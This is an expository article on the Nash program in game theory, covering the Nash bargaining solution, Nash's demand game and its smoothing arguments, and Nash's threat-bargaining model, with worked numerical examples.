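# Reducing cooperative games to non-cooperative games: the Nash program and when the reduction works

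## What it means to reduce a cooperative game to a non-cooperative one

Two people can share a pie if they agree on how to cut it, and otherwise they get nothing. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, has two ways of treating this problem. In the non-cooperative approach, a theorist lists the moves open to each person and looks for choices that neither would want to change alone. In the cooperative approach, the theorist leaves out the moves, takes as given what the two can achieve together, and applies a rule that fixes a division. The Nash program, which the mathematician John Nash began in the early 1950s, is the attempt to connect the two approaches by finding negotiating procedures in which separate, self-interested choices lead to the division that the rule prescribes.

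The connection is worth looking for because self-interest alone does not determine the split. If two players dividing a pie of size 1 each write down the share they want, they get those shares if the total is at most 1, and nothing otherwise. When player 1 writes 0.7, player 2 does best to write 0.3, and the reverse is also true. So 0.7 and 0.3 is an equilibrium, but by the same reasoning so is 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.99 and 0.01. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, make the same point about commitments: if player 1 can commit to holding out for some share, player 2 does best to hold out for the rest, whatever that share is. They add that for years economists tended to think the split could be explained only by some vague notion of "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, left it to the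 players' psychology.

A cooperative solution specifies how two people divide a pie. The best known, Nash's, is the division that maximizes the product of their gains. If both value pie in proportion to its size, each gets half.

### Two descriptions of one situation

A *non-cooperative game*, such as the game of written demands, lists every player's possible moves and payoffs, and each player chooses separately. Theorists write such games either as a tree, which shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point, or as a table of strategies, where a strategy is a complete plan for every situation the player might meet.

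A *cooperative game* describes the payoffs each coalition can secure, with agreements assumed binding. A coalition is any group of players, from one person up to everybody (the "grand coalition"). The *characteristic function* v gives the worth v(S) of every coalition S. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives an example in which three people vote and any two of them can win. Every coalition of two or three is worth 1, and a person alone is worth 0. These values define the entire game, which doesn't specify who speaks first or how the votes are counted.

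Payoffs have *transferable utility* (TU) when players can transfer them one for one, as they can if all of them care only about money. A coalition's worth is then a single number. Payoffs from dividing the pie are not transferable in this way if player 1 values a share x1 at x1 and player 2 values a share x2 at √x2. Giving player 2 a first slice of 0.09 lowers player 1's payoff by 0.09 and raises player 2's by 0.3, but the same slice raises player 2's payoff by only 0.1 if player 2 already has 0.16. A single number therefore can't describe what the two players have to share, so the cooperative game must include the whole set of payoff pairs they can reach.

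A *solution concept* is a rule that assigns to each cooperative game a payoff division or a set of divisions. A crude example is splitting the grand coalition's worth equally, which gives each person a third in the voting game.

In *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, Serrano (2004) prefers to define cooperative theory by its starting point, which is coalitions and the payoffs feasible for them. Each coalition is a "black box" whose inner arrangements stay undescribed. On this view, the Nash program opens the box by replacing a statement about groups with a set of individual decisions inside a negotiation. Serrano also discusses several misunderstandings that the word "cooperative" causes. Cooperative theory is not a theory of fairness, since some of its solutions allow very lopsided divisions, and non-cooperative theorists also study cooperation, through repeated games.

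### Equilibrium, and two ways to narrow it

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided players may randomise. Many games have several. In one of Nash's examples, two players each pick one of two options, and each gets 1 if they match and loses 10 if they don't. It is an equilibrium for both to pick the first option, or for both to pick the second. It is also an equilibrium for each to choose by tossing a coin, which gives each an average payoff of −4.5.

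Multiple equilibria matter for the reduction because Nash wanted games to have *values*, and a game has a value for a player only if every equilibrium gives that player the same payoff. The matching game has no value for either player, since two of its equilibria give each player 1 and the third, the coin toss, gives each −4.5. The game of written demands has no value either, since player 1's equilibrium share can be anything from nothing to the whole pie.

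Later theorists reduced the number of equilibria by adding requirements. Suppose player 1 makes one offer, which player 2 can accept or refuse. If player 2 plans to refuse anything below 0.6 and player 1 offers 0.6, neither gains by deviating alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Yet if player 1 did offer 0.1, player 2 would accept, because refusing yields 0 and accepting yields √0.1, about 0.32. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium that remains an equilibrium after every history, so the threats in it are credible. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game, player 1 offers nothing and player 2 accepts any offer. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the idea after noticing that a Nash equilibrium can contain irrational strategies, as John Harsanyi recalled at a seminar held when they shared the Nobel prize in economics with Nash (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues,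 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*).

Subgame perfection is often still too weak when three or more people bargain. Many results for such games therefore rely on a *stationary equilibrium*, a subgame-perfect equilibrium whose strategies ignore past offers except as they change who is still bargaining. Binmore and colleagues explain why this condition is stronger than it looks. Suppose player 1's equilibrium strategy is to offer an even split, but player 1 has demanded 60:40 in every round so far. Under stationarity, player 2 must still expect the even split next time. The condition thus restricts what players believe about each other as well as how complicated their plans are. It is fair to ask whether real bargainers would be so slow to learn whenever a result relies on this condition.

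### Nash's proposal

The Nash program is named for a proposal Nash made in two paragraphs at the end of his 1951 paper. In the cooperative games he describes there, players have strategies and payoffs as usual, but can also communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces. (Much of the later literature drops the strategies and starts from the characteristic function.) To analyse such a game, one models the negotiation that precedes play. Each step of the negotiation, such as an offer, a threat or an acceptance, becomes a move in a larger non-cooperative game that covers the whole situation. One then looks for the equilibria of the larger game and, if it has values, takes them as the values of the cooperative game. The remaining problem is to find "a suitable, and convincing, non-cooperative model for the negotiation". Nash reported having done this for all finite two-person cooperative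 games and for some special games with more players.

That passage contains two requirements. The larger game must have values, which can be checked mathematically, and the model must be convincing, for which Nash gave no test. The game of written demands does not meet the first requirement. In 1953 Nash repaired it by making the edge of the pie slightly uncertain, so that nobody knows exactly which demands are compatible. Whether a given set of negotiating rules, or *protocol*, is convincing remains a matter of judgement, and most arguments over particular reductions concern this.

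The proposal took a long time to catch on. By Harsanyi's account, Nash's papers at first led theorists to develop cooperative and non-cooperative theory as nearly separate disciplines, with most of the effort going into cooperative solutions. Interest shifted towards non-cooperative models of bargaining only in about the 1970s. Serrano's (2020) rough yearly counts of papers in the program total 69 for 2006 to 2020. Theorists have now found protocols for most of the main cooperative solutions. The notable exception is the stable set, which von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed.

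### The bargaining problem and Nash's axioms

Most of these protocols are designed to reach a solution that is older than the Nash program. Harold Kuhn, who knew Nash as a graduate student, says that Nash worked it out as an undergraduate, for an elective course in international economics, without knowing that game theory existed. Nash published it in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950).

A bargaining problem consists of the set U of payoff pairs that two players can reach by agreement and the *disagreement point* d, the payoffs they receive if they don't agree. At least one agreement must be better than d for both players. The set U is closed, bounded and convex. Convexity means that any point on the straight line between two reachable pairs is also reachable, which Nash justified by letting the players agree on a lottery between two bargains. In the pie example used throughout, the players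 divide a pie of size 1 into shares x1 and x2, their payoffs are u1 = x1 and u2 = √x2, and both get 0 if they disagree. When player 1 gets u1, player 2 can get at most √(1 − u1).

A bargaining solution picks one point of U for every such problem. Osborne (2018), in the lecture course *ECO2030*, sets out the four conditions in their modern form:

- Efficiency: the solution is never a point that leaves both players worse off than some other point in U.
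- Symmetry: if swapping the players changes neither U nor d, they get equal payoffs. Nash read this as equal bargaining skill.
- Scale invariance: the payoffs are utilities that record how a person ranks gambles, and such numbers have no natural unit or zero. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant, must leave the agreement itself unchanged.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become unavailable, but the old solution is still available and d is the same, the old solution stands.

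Nash numbered only three of these. He built scale invariance into the way he used utilities, and he set the disagreement payoffs at zero.

Only the *Nash bargaining solution* meets all four conditions. It is the point of U that maximises (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2), among the points that give neither player less than disagreement would. For the pie, this means maximising x1√(1 − x1), or equivalently its square, x1²(1 − x1). The derivative of the square, 2x1 − 3x1², is zero at x1 = 2/3, so player 1 gets two thirds of the pie and player 2 gets one third. The product is then about 0.385, compared with 0.354 for an even split.

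The pie example shows how the proof gets from these mild conditions to a product. At the division (2/3, 1/3), the payoffs are 2/3 and 1/√3. Scale invariance lets us multiply player 1's payoffs by 3/2 and player 2's by √3, so that both payoffs at this division become 1.

In the new units, no reachable pair of payoffs adds up to more than 2. If one did, the players could agree on a lottery that gave a small chance of that pair and otherwise gave (1, 1), and the product of their expected payoffs would exceed 1. That is impossible, because the product is largest at (1, 1). So the reachable set fits inside the triangle of non-negative pairs that add up to 2 or less. The triangle is symmetric, so by symmetry and efficiency its solution is (1, 1). Removing the pairs that the players cannot reach leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is still the solution. Converting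 back to the original units gives the shares 2/3 and 1/3. The same steps work for any bargaining problem once the disagreement point is moved to zero.

Player 2 does worse because they are risk-averse. A coin toss for the whole pie gives player 2 an expected utility of 1/2, the same as a quarter of the pie for certain, while player 1 values the toss the same as half the pie for certain. With u2 = x2 the split would be even, so risk aversion reduces player 2's share by a sixth of the pie.

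In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small items such as a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a pen. In the solution, Bill gives Jack four items in return for three, so Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product only 56.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition most open to doubt. Suppose a new rule bars player 1 from taking more than two thirds of the pie. The Nash bargaining solution stays the same, although player 1 now gets the most the rule allows and player 2 could still have had everything. This seems odd if you think of bargaining as matching concessions. Nash argued that two people who would settle on a bargain with every option open should be willing to rule out options they were not going to use. Replacing this condition with another gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky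 solution, which has its own protocol.

### Why have both the axioms and the protocol

The four conditions don't concern how people negotiate, so two negotiations with the same U and the same d get the same solution, even if one is a face-to-face argument and the other an exchange of sealed letters. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) carried out the 1951 proposal for two players, deriving the same solution from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. Nash wrote that each approach "helps to justify and clarify the other."

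A protocol that ends at two thirds and one third shows that people who care only about their own payoffs could get there, which no list of axioms can show. But it shows this only for that protocol, and Nash admitted that no model can contain every bargaining device. Binmore and colleagues say that cooperative theory is in a sense "too general" and non-cooperative theory "too special". In the division of labour they describe, cooperative theory gives someone studying wage disputes a simple formula, and the protocol is the better guide to which formula fits and what to enter as the disagreement point.

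Serrano's 2004 survey is more reluctant to say that a protocol justifies a solution. Theorists often call a successful protocol the non-cooperative "foundation" of a solution. Serrano avoids the term because a particular game tree is often less robust than a foundation should be, and would rather use it for the axioms. This seems right, at least where a small change in who moves when would change the answer.

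### A game with three players

In the pie example, only the two players together can produce anything. Bargaining becomes harder to model when smaller groups can also produce something. The second running example is a TU game with three players, where the grand coalition N has value v(N) = 60, v({1,2}) = v({1,3}) = 54, and every other coalition is worth 0. Player 1 could be the owner of a workshop, and players 2 and 3 workers. The owner and one worker make 54, a second worker adds 6, and without the owner the workers make nothing.

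A solution concept for this game has to take account of what every coalition can earn, not only the 60 that all three players earn together. If one treated the game as a three-person bargaining problem with disagreement payoffs of 0, the product x1·x2·x3 would be largest at 20 each. But the owner and either worker could leave, make 54 and take 27 each, so it is hard to see why the owner would settle for 20. Theorists have several concepts that consider every coalition, including the Shapley value, the nucleolus and the core, and the first two pay the workers quite different amounts here. A protocol for the workshop must also specify more than one for the pie. Besides fixing who makes an offer and who answers, the modeller has to decide what happens to a worker whose offer the owner turns down, and whether two players may sign a contract without the third.

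## Simultaneous demands: Nash's demand game

Nash's own protocol is the *demand game*. The players submit written demands simultaneously, and they get their disagreement payoffs if the demands are incompatible. In the 1953 paper, the players first choose threats that determine these payoffs, but the demand game can also be studied by itself, with disagreement worth 0 to each player.

Nash stated the demands in units of utility. Serrano states them as shares of the pie because physical shares are easier to enforce. An umpire can check that shares of 0.7 and 0.3 add up to one pie without knowing how much either player values the pie.

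The rules make every demand final, which is a strong assumption. Binmore and colleagues read the game as a model of bargaining in which both sides can commit to take-it-or-leave-it positions. Like the economist Thomas Schelling, they doubt that real bargainers can often do that.

### Every split is an equilibrium

Any two demands that add up to exactly 1, such as 0.7 and 0.3, are an equilibrium. Demands that add up to less than 1 never are, because either player could safely ask for more. If the demands add up to more than 1, a player can usually do better by asking only for what the other has left. The exception is when both demand the whole pie. Neither can then gain by asking for less, because the other has left nothing, so this disagreement is also an equilibrium.

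That list is complete if the players don't randomise. If they do, there are many more equilibria. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, mentions one in which both players randomise between asking for 30% and asking for 70%. If both value pie in proportion to its size, each asks for 30% with probability 3/7. Asking for 30% always succeeds, while asking for 70% succeeds only against 30%, so each demand yields 30% of the pie on average. Both players ask for 70%, and so get nothing, about a third of the time.

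The Nash bargaining solution of the pie example, which gives two thirds to player 1 and one third to player 2, is one of these equilibria. The plain demand game fails as a reduction because its rules do not single out this equilibrium from the others.

### An uncertain pie

Nash proposed choosing among the equilibria by studying their "relative stabilities". In the original game, a player's payoff drops abruptly to 0 when the demands exceed what is available. Nash replaced this drop with a steep but gradual decline, looked for the equilibria of the altered game, and then made the decline steeper until it approached the original drop. The gradual decline can represent uncertainty about the amount to be divided. For example, a firm and a union may bargain over next year's revenue before anyone knows what it will be.

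Let F(s) be the probability that the pie turns out smaller than s, and let f be its density, the rate at which F rises. The players get their demands only if the pie is large enough for both, so player i expects

u_i(x_i) × [1 − F(x1 + x2)].

A slightly higher demand improves the deal at the rate u_i′ and makes it less likely at the rate f. At the best demand these two effects cancel:

u_i′(x_i) × [1 − F(x1 + x2)] = u_i(x_i) × f(x1 + x2).

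Rearranging this for each player gives

(1 − F)/f = u1/u1′ = u2/u2′,

where F and f take their values at x1 + x2. The left-hand side is the same for both players because they face the same uncertain pie.

Suppose a pie of known size s is divided to maximize the Nash product, u1(x1) × u2(s − x1). Setting the derivative to zero gives u1′u2 = u1u2′, or u1/u1′ = u2/u2′, which is the same condition the players' demands satisfy. On a graph of the two payoffs, this is the point where a curve of constant Nash product just touches the frontier of payoffs available from a pie of size s. So the players' demands are the Nash bargaining solution for a pie of size x1 + x2, however large the uncertainty.

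Suppose the pie is certain to be between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. In equilibrium the demands can't add up to less than 1 − ε, because either player could ask for more at no risk, and demands that add up to 1 + ε or more never succeed. As ε shrinks to 0, the total must approach 1, so the demands must approach the Nash bargaining solution of the original pie. If no demand may exceed 1, the noise also rules out equilibria in which the players never agree, because asking for a little less than ε sometimes succeeds against a player who demands the whole pie.

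Serrano points out that the players compare only small gains and losses near the point of agreement. This fits Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, since divisions far from that point do not affect the agreement.

### The pie example

For the pie, u1/u1′ = x1 and u2/u2′ = 2x2. Player 1 therefore always demands twice as much as player 2, whatever F is. How much they demand in total does depend on F. Take

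F(s) = ((s − 1 + ε)/2ε)² for s between 1 − ε and 1 + ε,

so that the density climbs steadily from 0 at the lower edge. With t = (s − 1 + ε)/2ε, this means F = t² and f = t/ε, and the equilibrium condition becomes

ε(1 − t²)/t = (2/3)(1 − ε + 2εt).

At ε = 0.1 the equation simplifies to 0.233t² + 0.6t − 0.1 = 0, so t is about 0.157. Player 1 demands 0.621 and player 2 demands 0.310, for a total of 0.931, and they reach agreement with probability 1 − t², about 0.975.

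At these demands, if player 1 asks for another 0.001 of the pie, a deal becomes worth 0.16% more to player 1 but 0.16% less likely. For player 2, the same 0.001 is 0.32% more pie, but only 0.16% more utility because of the square root. Risk aversion therefore reduces player 2's share in the demand game. At an even split, player 1 would still gain enough from a higher demand to justify the risk, but player 2 would not.

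### Why the noise has to be smooth

Now suppose that every pie size between 1 − ε and 1 + ε is equally likely. The density is then 0 below 1 − ε and jumps to 1/(2ε) at that point. Let the demands add up to exactly 1 − ε, so that they are sure to succeed. If player 1 asks for k more, the expected payoff is

(x1 + k)(1 − k/2ε).

The slope of player 1's payoff from asking for k more is 1 − x1/(2ε) at k = 0. This is zero or negative if x1 is at least 2ε, and the slope only falls as k grows. Player 2's payoff from asking for k more is √(x2 + k) × (1 − k/(2ε)), which doesn't rise with k if x2 is at least ε. So any demands that add up to 1 − ε, with x1 ≥ 2ε and x2 ≥ ε, are an equilibrium.

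| ε | Demands with the smooth F | Player 1's equilibrium demands with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.621 and 0.310 | anything from 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.660 and 0.330 | anything from 0.02 to 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.666 and 0.333 | anything from 0.002 to 0.998 |

Uniform noise thus selects almost nothing, and the less of it there is, the less it selects. In Serrano's statement of Nash's theorem, the pie size has a density with 1 in its support, and the distribution narrows to certainty. Uniform noise satisfies that description, so the theorem needs a further condition: the density must not jump upwards at any point where agreement is still possible. (The smooth F in the example does have a jump, at 1 + ε, but this is harmless because the density falls there and the players' payoffs are already 0.)

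Binmore and colleagues include the missing condition. In their version, the probability of agreement, p, is a differentiable function of the two payoffs the players demand. It is 0 outside the reachable set U, and 1 inside U except within ε of the frontier. They also require p to be quasi-concave, which means that the pairs of demands with at least any given probability of agreement form a convex set.

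This lets them prove the result for any bargaining problem, including those where the players aren't dividing a pie. Suppose that in equilibrium the players reach agreement with probability c. The first-order conditions imply that the equilibrium has the largest Nash product of any pair of demands that succeeds with probability c or more. Those include every pair sure to succeed, and the one of these with the largest Nash product approaches the Nash bargaining solution as ε shrinks. The equilibrium's Nash product is at least as large as that pair's and can't exceed the maximum over U, so the equilibrium must approach the solution too. An equilibrium with some chance of agreement always exists, because any pair of demands that maximises u1 × u2 × p is one. With one player's demand fixed, maximising that product is the same as maximising the other player's expected payoff.

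The condition is mathematically mild, but it makes the result depend heavily on a fine detail of the distribution. A density that rises from 0 to the uniform level over a tiny interval satisfies it, and so restores the Nash bargaining solution, although no bargainer could tell such a distribution from the uniform one. The incentives are also weak. With the smooth F and ε = 0.01, if the players demand 0.5 and 0.49, player 1's best deviation gains about 0.0002 of the pie.

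### Surviving every kind of smoothing

The game theorist Eric van Damme found a formulation, described in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020), that doesn't depend on picking the right noise. If the players demand payoffs x = (x1, x2), they get them with probability h(x), so player i's expected payoff is x_i × h(x). The function h must be continuous and always positive, and it must equal 1 whenever the demands fit. When the demands are more than ε away from any pair that fits, both h and x1 × x2 × h must be less than ε. An equilibrium of the plain demand game is *H-essential* if, for every sequence of such functions with ε shrinking to 0, the altered games have equilibria that converge to it.

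Van Damme proved that the Nash bargaining solution is H-essential and that no other equilibrium is. It survives because the demands that maximise x1 × x2 × h are always an equilibrium of the altered game, and they always end up at the solution. To eliminate the other splits, a single family of functions is enough:

h = exp(−(γ − 1)²/ε),

where γ is the factor by which one would have to enlarge U to make the demands fit. Under this h the game has only one equilibrium, in which both players ask for γ times their Nash payoff and γ(γ − 1) = ε. At ε = 0.01, each asks for about 1% too much, and they reach agreement 99% of the time.

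Because h only has to be continuous, it can have a kink like the one that uniform noise produces, and with such an h many other splits survive. This is consistent with van Damme's theorem, since an H-essential equilibrium has to survive every h. The theorem shows that no smoothing in the class eliminates the Nash bargaining solution, but it doesn't show that a particular smoothing would lead bargainers to it.

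Duman and Trockel argue that the symmetric Nash solution is no more stable than the asymmetric ones. They change the altered game so that player 1 expects x1 × h^(1/2α) and player 2 expects x2 × h^(1/(2(1−α))), for some α between 0 and 1. At α = 1/2 this is van Damme's game. For any other α the same proof works, and the only surviving equilibrium is an asymmetric Nash solution, the point of U that maximises x1^α × x2^(1−α). Every efficient split that gives both players something is therefore the stable one for some α.

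In the pie example, α = 1/3 leads to an even split, but it requires the players to disagree about the odds. If h is 0.9 for some pair of demands, player 1 acts as if the chance of agreement were 85%, and player 2 as if it were 92%. Two people with the same information about the same pie would have no reason to disagree, and if they give the same odds, α is 1/2. So Duman and Trockel are right that smoothing alone doesn't produce symmetry. Nash's axioms state the symmetry openly, while the demand game gets it from the assumption that both players give the same odds. That assumption seems reasonable for an uncertain pie and less so for other kinds of uncertainty.

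### A fact about bargaining or a way to choose an equilibrium

Soon after Nash's paper, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in their textbook *Games and Decisions* that the smoothing argument was ingenious and mathematically sound, but "we fail to see why it is relevant". Their complaint is fair if the noise is only a mathematical device. Without noise the game has a continuum of equilibria, and it is unclear why two people who know the exact size of the pie should care which equilibrium would survive if they were unsure of it.

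Later theorists mostly defended the device by comparing it to others. In *Bargaining and markets*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) relate it to Selten's trembling-hand perfection, which keeps only equilibria that survive when players make small mistakes. Duman and Trockel reject the comparison, arguing that Selten's test separates equilibria that differ in structure, whereas the efficient equilibria of the demand game are all stable in the same way, each for its own α.

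Alternatively, one can treat the noise as real. The result then predicts how people bargain over something uncertain, but the shape of the uncertainty becomes an empirical question, and if it is uniform the prediction disappears. Real uncertainty also gives the players new options. In *On the Nash Bargaining Solution with Noise* (2002; journal version 2004), Güth, Ritzberger and van Damme let each player either commit to a demand before the size of the pie is known or wait until everyone can see it. If the uncertainty is small, this game has two strict equilibria, in which each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other's, and in each of them one player takes almost everything.

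It is easy to see why if a player who waits gets whatever the other's demand leaves over. Against any fixed demand, waiting is then at least as good as committing, since the waiting player collects at least as much whenever a committed demand would have succeeded, and also collects when the pie is a little too small for it. So the equilibrium in which both commit, on which Nash's argument depends, falls apart. In the pie example with ε = 0.1, if player 2 waits, player 1 does best to demand about 0.92, which leaves player 2 about 0.11 on average. (The average pie under this F is slightly larger than 1.)

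Güth and colleagues get roughly the Nash bargaining solution when a commitment settles only who makes the first offer. In all their versions, at least one player commits despite the risk of losing the whole pie. If we take the noise literally, this is a more serious problem than the uniform distribution, because the uncertainty that is supposed to select the Nash bargaining solution also gives players a reason to leave the simultaneous demand game.

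### Other sources of risk

The uncertainty could also concern the other player. Rasmusen notes that Ken Binmore and Hans Carlsson each studied players who sometimes make errors in announcing their demands. The trade-off is much the same, since asking for more raises the chance that the demands clash. In *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty in the Nash Demand Game*, each player is slightly unsure what the other will demand. If they are equally unsure, only the Nash bargaining solution remains as the uncertainty vanishes. Otherwise an asymmetric solution remains, and the less uncertain player gets the bigger share. Duman and Trockel's α can then be read as reflecting a difference in the players' uncertainty, which could easily arise if one knows the other better.

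Rasmusen's own model drops demands altogether. Each player chooses a level of toughness, r1 or r2. Player 1's share is r1/(r1 + r2), and negotiations break down with a probability that rises with both levels. If that probability is (r1 + r2)/12, player 1 expects

r1/(r1 + r2) − r1/12,

and the only equilibrium is r1 = r2 = 3. The players split the pie evenly when they agree, but they fail to agree half the time. Breakdown needn't be that common. If its probability is ((r1 + r2)/12)^k, it happens with probability 1/(k + 1) in equilibrium, so one time in six at k = 5, and the split is still even. The reasoning is simple: a player with the bigger share has more to lose from a breakdown, and so less reason to be tough.

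Rasmusen proves that the even split is the only equilibrium for a wide class of such functions, as long as the two players are alike, and that a more risk-averse player gets less. But the model isn't a reduction of the Nash bargaining solution. With the pie example's utilities and the same sharing rule, the equilibrium condition is x1² = 2x2², and player 1 gets about 0.586 of the pie instead of the Nash solution's 0.667. The shortfall comes from the sharing rule, under which extra toughness adds less to a share that is already large. Rasmusen assumes this rule rather than deriving it from the players' actions.

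Other models keep the demands but let players back down from them. Binmore and colleagues describe one that John Harsanyi built on earlier work by Frederik Zeuthen. If the opening demands are incompatible, both players decide at the same time whether to concede or hold out. If one concedes, the other's proposal takes effect. If both concede, each gets only what the other offered, and if both hold out, they get nothing. This second stage has three equilibria, and Harsanyi used principles of rationality to argue for the one with the largest Nash product.

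Suppose player 1 demands 0.8 of the pie and player 2 demands 0.5. The product of their utilities is 0.358 under player 1's proposal and 0.354 under player 2's, so player 2 concedes. The product is largest when player 1 gets two thirds and player 2 gets one third, so the players open with these demands. This approach avoids the noise, but it relies on Harsanyi's principles to select the outcome.

In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, a player who backs down from a demand suffers a loss, but players don't know how large it will be when they make their demands. Bargaining can then end in deadlock, and larger losses from backing down don't necessarily make deadlock less likely.

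### Demands as rule-breaking

Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi (2026), in *Equilibrium and Infeasibility*, treat excessive demands as a violation of the rules. They study games in which one player's choices limit what another may do, sometimes leaving the other no permissible move. They allow the forbidden moves but penalize them, find the equilibria, and take the limit of these equilibria as the penalty grows without bound. In one version of dividing a pie, each player needs a minimum share and also wants to leave some of the pie unused. When the players disagree about how much to leave, the game has no ordinary equilibrium, but the penalty method still gives demands of 0.6 and 0.3.

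The demand game fits this scheme if one takes logarithms. A player who maximises log(x_i) minus a penalty also maximises x_i times a factor that shrinks as the penalty grows, and this factor serves as van Damme's h. Reulke and colleagues use this to prove that an H-essential equilibrium is also a solution of the penalised game, for every penalty that is the same for both players.

The converse is false. If the penalty is proportional to the distance by which the demands overshoot, every division of the pie is a solution. This is because, as with uniform noise, the loss from asking for too much starts abruptly at the edge, so once the penalty is large, neither player gains by going even slightly over.

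## Bargaining with threats that must be carried out

If two people can't agree on how to divide a pie, both get nothing, and neither can change that. But in many disputes the players have some control over how bad a breakdown will be. When a firm and a union fail to agree, the union can strike or work slowly, and the firm can close the plant or hire replacements. Nash designed his full 1953 model for such cases, so its disagreement point depends on what the players threaten to do.

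The model starts from an ordinary two-player game in which each player has several strategies and may randomise. Bargaining then takes three steps:

1. Each player commits to a threat, which is a strategy to use if the talks fail. They choose simultaneously.
2. After seeing both threats, the players submit demands, again simultaneously.
3. If some lottery over the outcomes of the original game gives both players at least what they demanded, they get their demands. Otherwise both must carry out their threats, and the resulting payoffs are their disagreement payoffs.

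Once the threats are fixed, the players face a demand game with a known disagreement point d, in which smoothing selects the Nash bargaining solution relative to d. The players' incentives in the threat stage depend on this selection. If both expected an even split whatever the threats were, and both always preferred an even split to disagreement, neither would gain from a harsher threat.

### The contest over threats

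The Nash bargaining solution is always efficient, so if a change of threat gives player 1 a better agreement, it must give player 2 a worse one. The game of choosing threats is therefore *strictly competitive*, meaning that the players' interests are exactly opposed, even if they could both gain a lot by cooperating in the original game.

This is why the threat game has a value. Suppose it had two equilibria, and player 1 did better in the first. In the first equilibrium, player 2 can't gain by switching to their threat from the second, so player 1 can't lose from this switch. In the second equilibrium, player 1 can't gain by switching to their threat from the first. Both switches lead to the same pair of threats, player 1's from the first equilibrium and player 2's from the second. That pair must be at least as good for player 1 as the first equilibrium and no better than the second, so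 player 1 can't have done better in the first.

Nash also proved that at least one equilibrium exists. HKUST's game theory lecture notes, *Coalitions and bargaining*, show that on a graph of the two payoffs, if the frontier is straight near the agreement, the line from the disagreement point to the agreement rises as steeply as the frontier falls. All disagreement points on such a line therefore lead to the same agreement. If player 1 mixes two threats, the disagreement point falls between the points the two threats would produce, so the agreement is no worse for player 1 than the worse of the agreements those threats would lead to separately. Together with continuity, this guarantees an equilibrium by a standard fixed-point theorem.

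### The formula for transferable utility

When the players can transfer payoffs one for one, the solution reduces to a short formula. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, derive it as follows. Let σ be the largest total payoff in any cell of the original game, and let the threats produce disagreement payoffs d1 and d2. The Nash bargaining solution gives each player their disagreement payoff plus half of the gain from agreeing, so player 1 gets

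d1 + (σ − d1 − d2)/2 = (σ + d1 − d2)/2,

and player 2 gets (σ − (d1 − d2))/2. Only the difference d1 − d2 matters. Player 1 wants it to be as large as possible and player 2 wants it to be as small as possible.

Write A for the table of player 1's payoffs and B for player 2's. The players are then in effect playing the zero-sum game A − B, in which player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. Von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value, here δ*: player 1 can guarantee an average of at least δ*, and player 2 can hold player 1 to it. The final payoffs are therefore

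(σ + δ*)/2 for player 1 and (σ − δ*)/2 for player 2.

Wiens, in *Operations Research*, works through the example of a couple choosing between a baseball game and the theatre. Player 1 prefers baseball and player 2 the theatre, but both would rather go out together than separately. In each cell, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2: baseball | Player 2: theatre |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: baseball** | 1, 0 | −0.6, −0.5 |
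| **Player 1: theatre** | −0.1, −0.4 | 0, 1 |

The couple can agree to alternate or to draw lots, which lets them reach any point on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Along this line, one player's gain equals the other's loss, so σ = 1 and the formula applies even though no money changes hands. The differences A − B are 1 and −0.1 in the top row, and 0.3 and −1 in the bottom row. Player 1 can keep the difference from falling below −0.1 by threatening to go to baseball, and player 2 can keep it from rising above −0.1 by threatening to go to the theatre. So δ* = −0.1, carrying out the threats would give (−0.6, −0.5), and the split is (0.45, 0.55), which means they go to the theatre 55% of the time. Without an agreement, player 1 would get 0.1 less than player 2, and the agreement preserves this gap.

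The disagreement point could instead be the players' *security levels*, the most each player can guarantee whatever the other does. Player 1 can guarantee about −0.035 by going to baseball 5.9% of the time, and player 2 can guarantee about −0.105 by going there 78.9% of the time. The split would then be about (0.535, 0.465), which is better for player 1.

These cautious strategies are poor threats, though. If player 1 threatens to go to the theatre 94% of the time, player 2 can threaten to go there too. A breakdown would then give player 2 about 0.91, and the formula would give player 1 less than 0.03. Player 1 does better by threatening to go to baseball, and then neither player can gain by changing their threat.

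If the frontier is a straight line with slope −m instead of −1, the threat game is the zero-sum game with matrix m·A − B instead of A − B. HKUST's notes give an example with cells (2, 4) and (−3, −10) in the top row, and (−8, −2) and (10, 1) in the bottom row. The efficient agreements mix (2, 4) with (10, 1), so m = 3/8. With security levels as the disagreement point, the players get about 7.50 and 1.94. In the threat game, player 1 threatens the bottom row and player 2 the left column, so a breakdown would give them −8 and −2, and they settle on 5 and 2.875.

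Player 1 makes a threat that would lead to −8 because the prospect of that outcome gives player 2 a reason to negotiate. Against player 2's threat, player 1's only other pure threat leads to (2, 4), which is already efficient, so player 1 would be stuck with 2.

### Threats that hurt the player who makes them

Suppose the couple's talks have failed. If player 2 is going to the theatre, player 1 would rather go there too and get 0 than go to baseball alone and get −0.6. If player 1 is going to baseball, player 2 would rather go there too and get 0 than go to the theatre alone and get −0.5. So neither wants to carry out their threat. If both know this, it is hard to see why the threats should affect the agreement.

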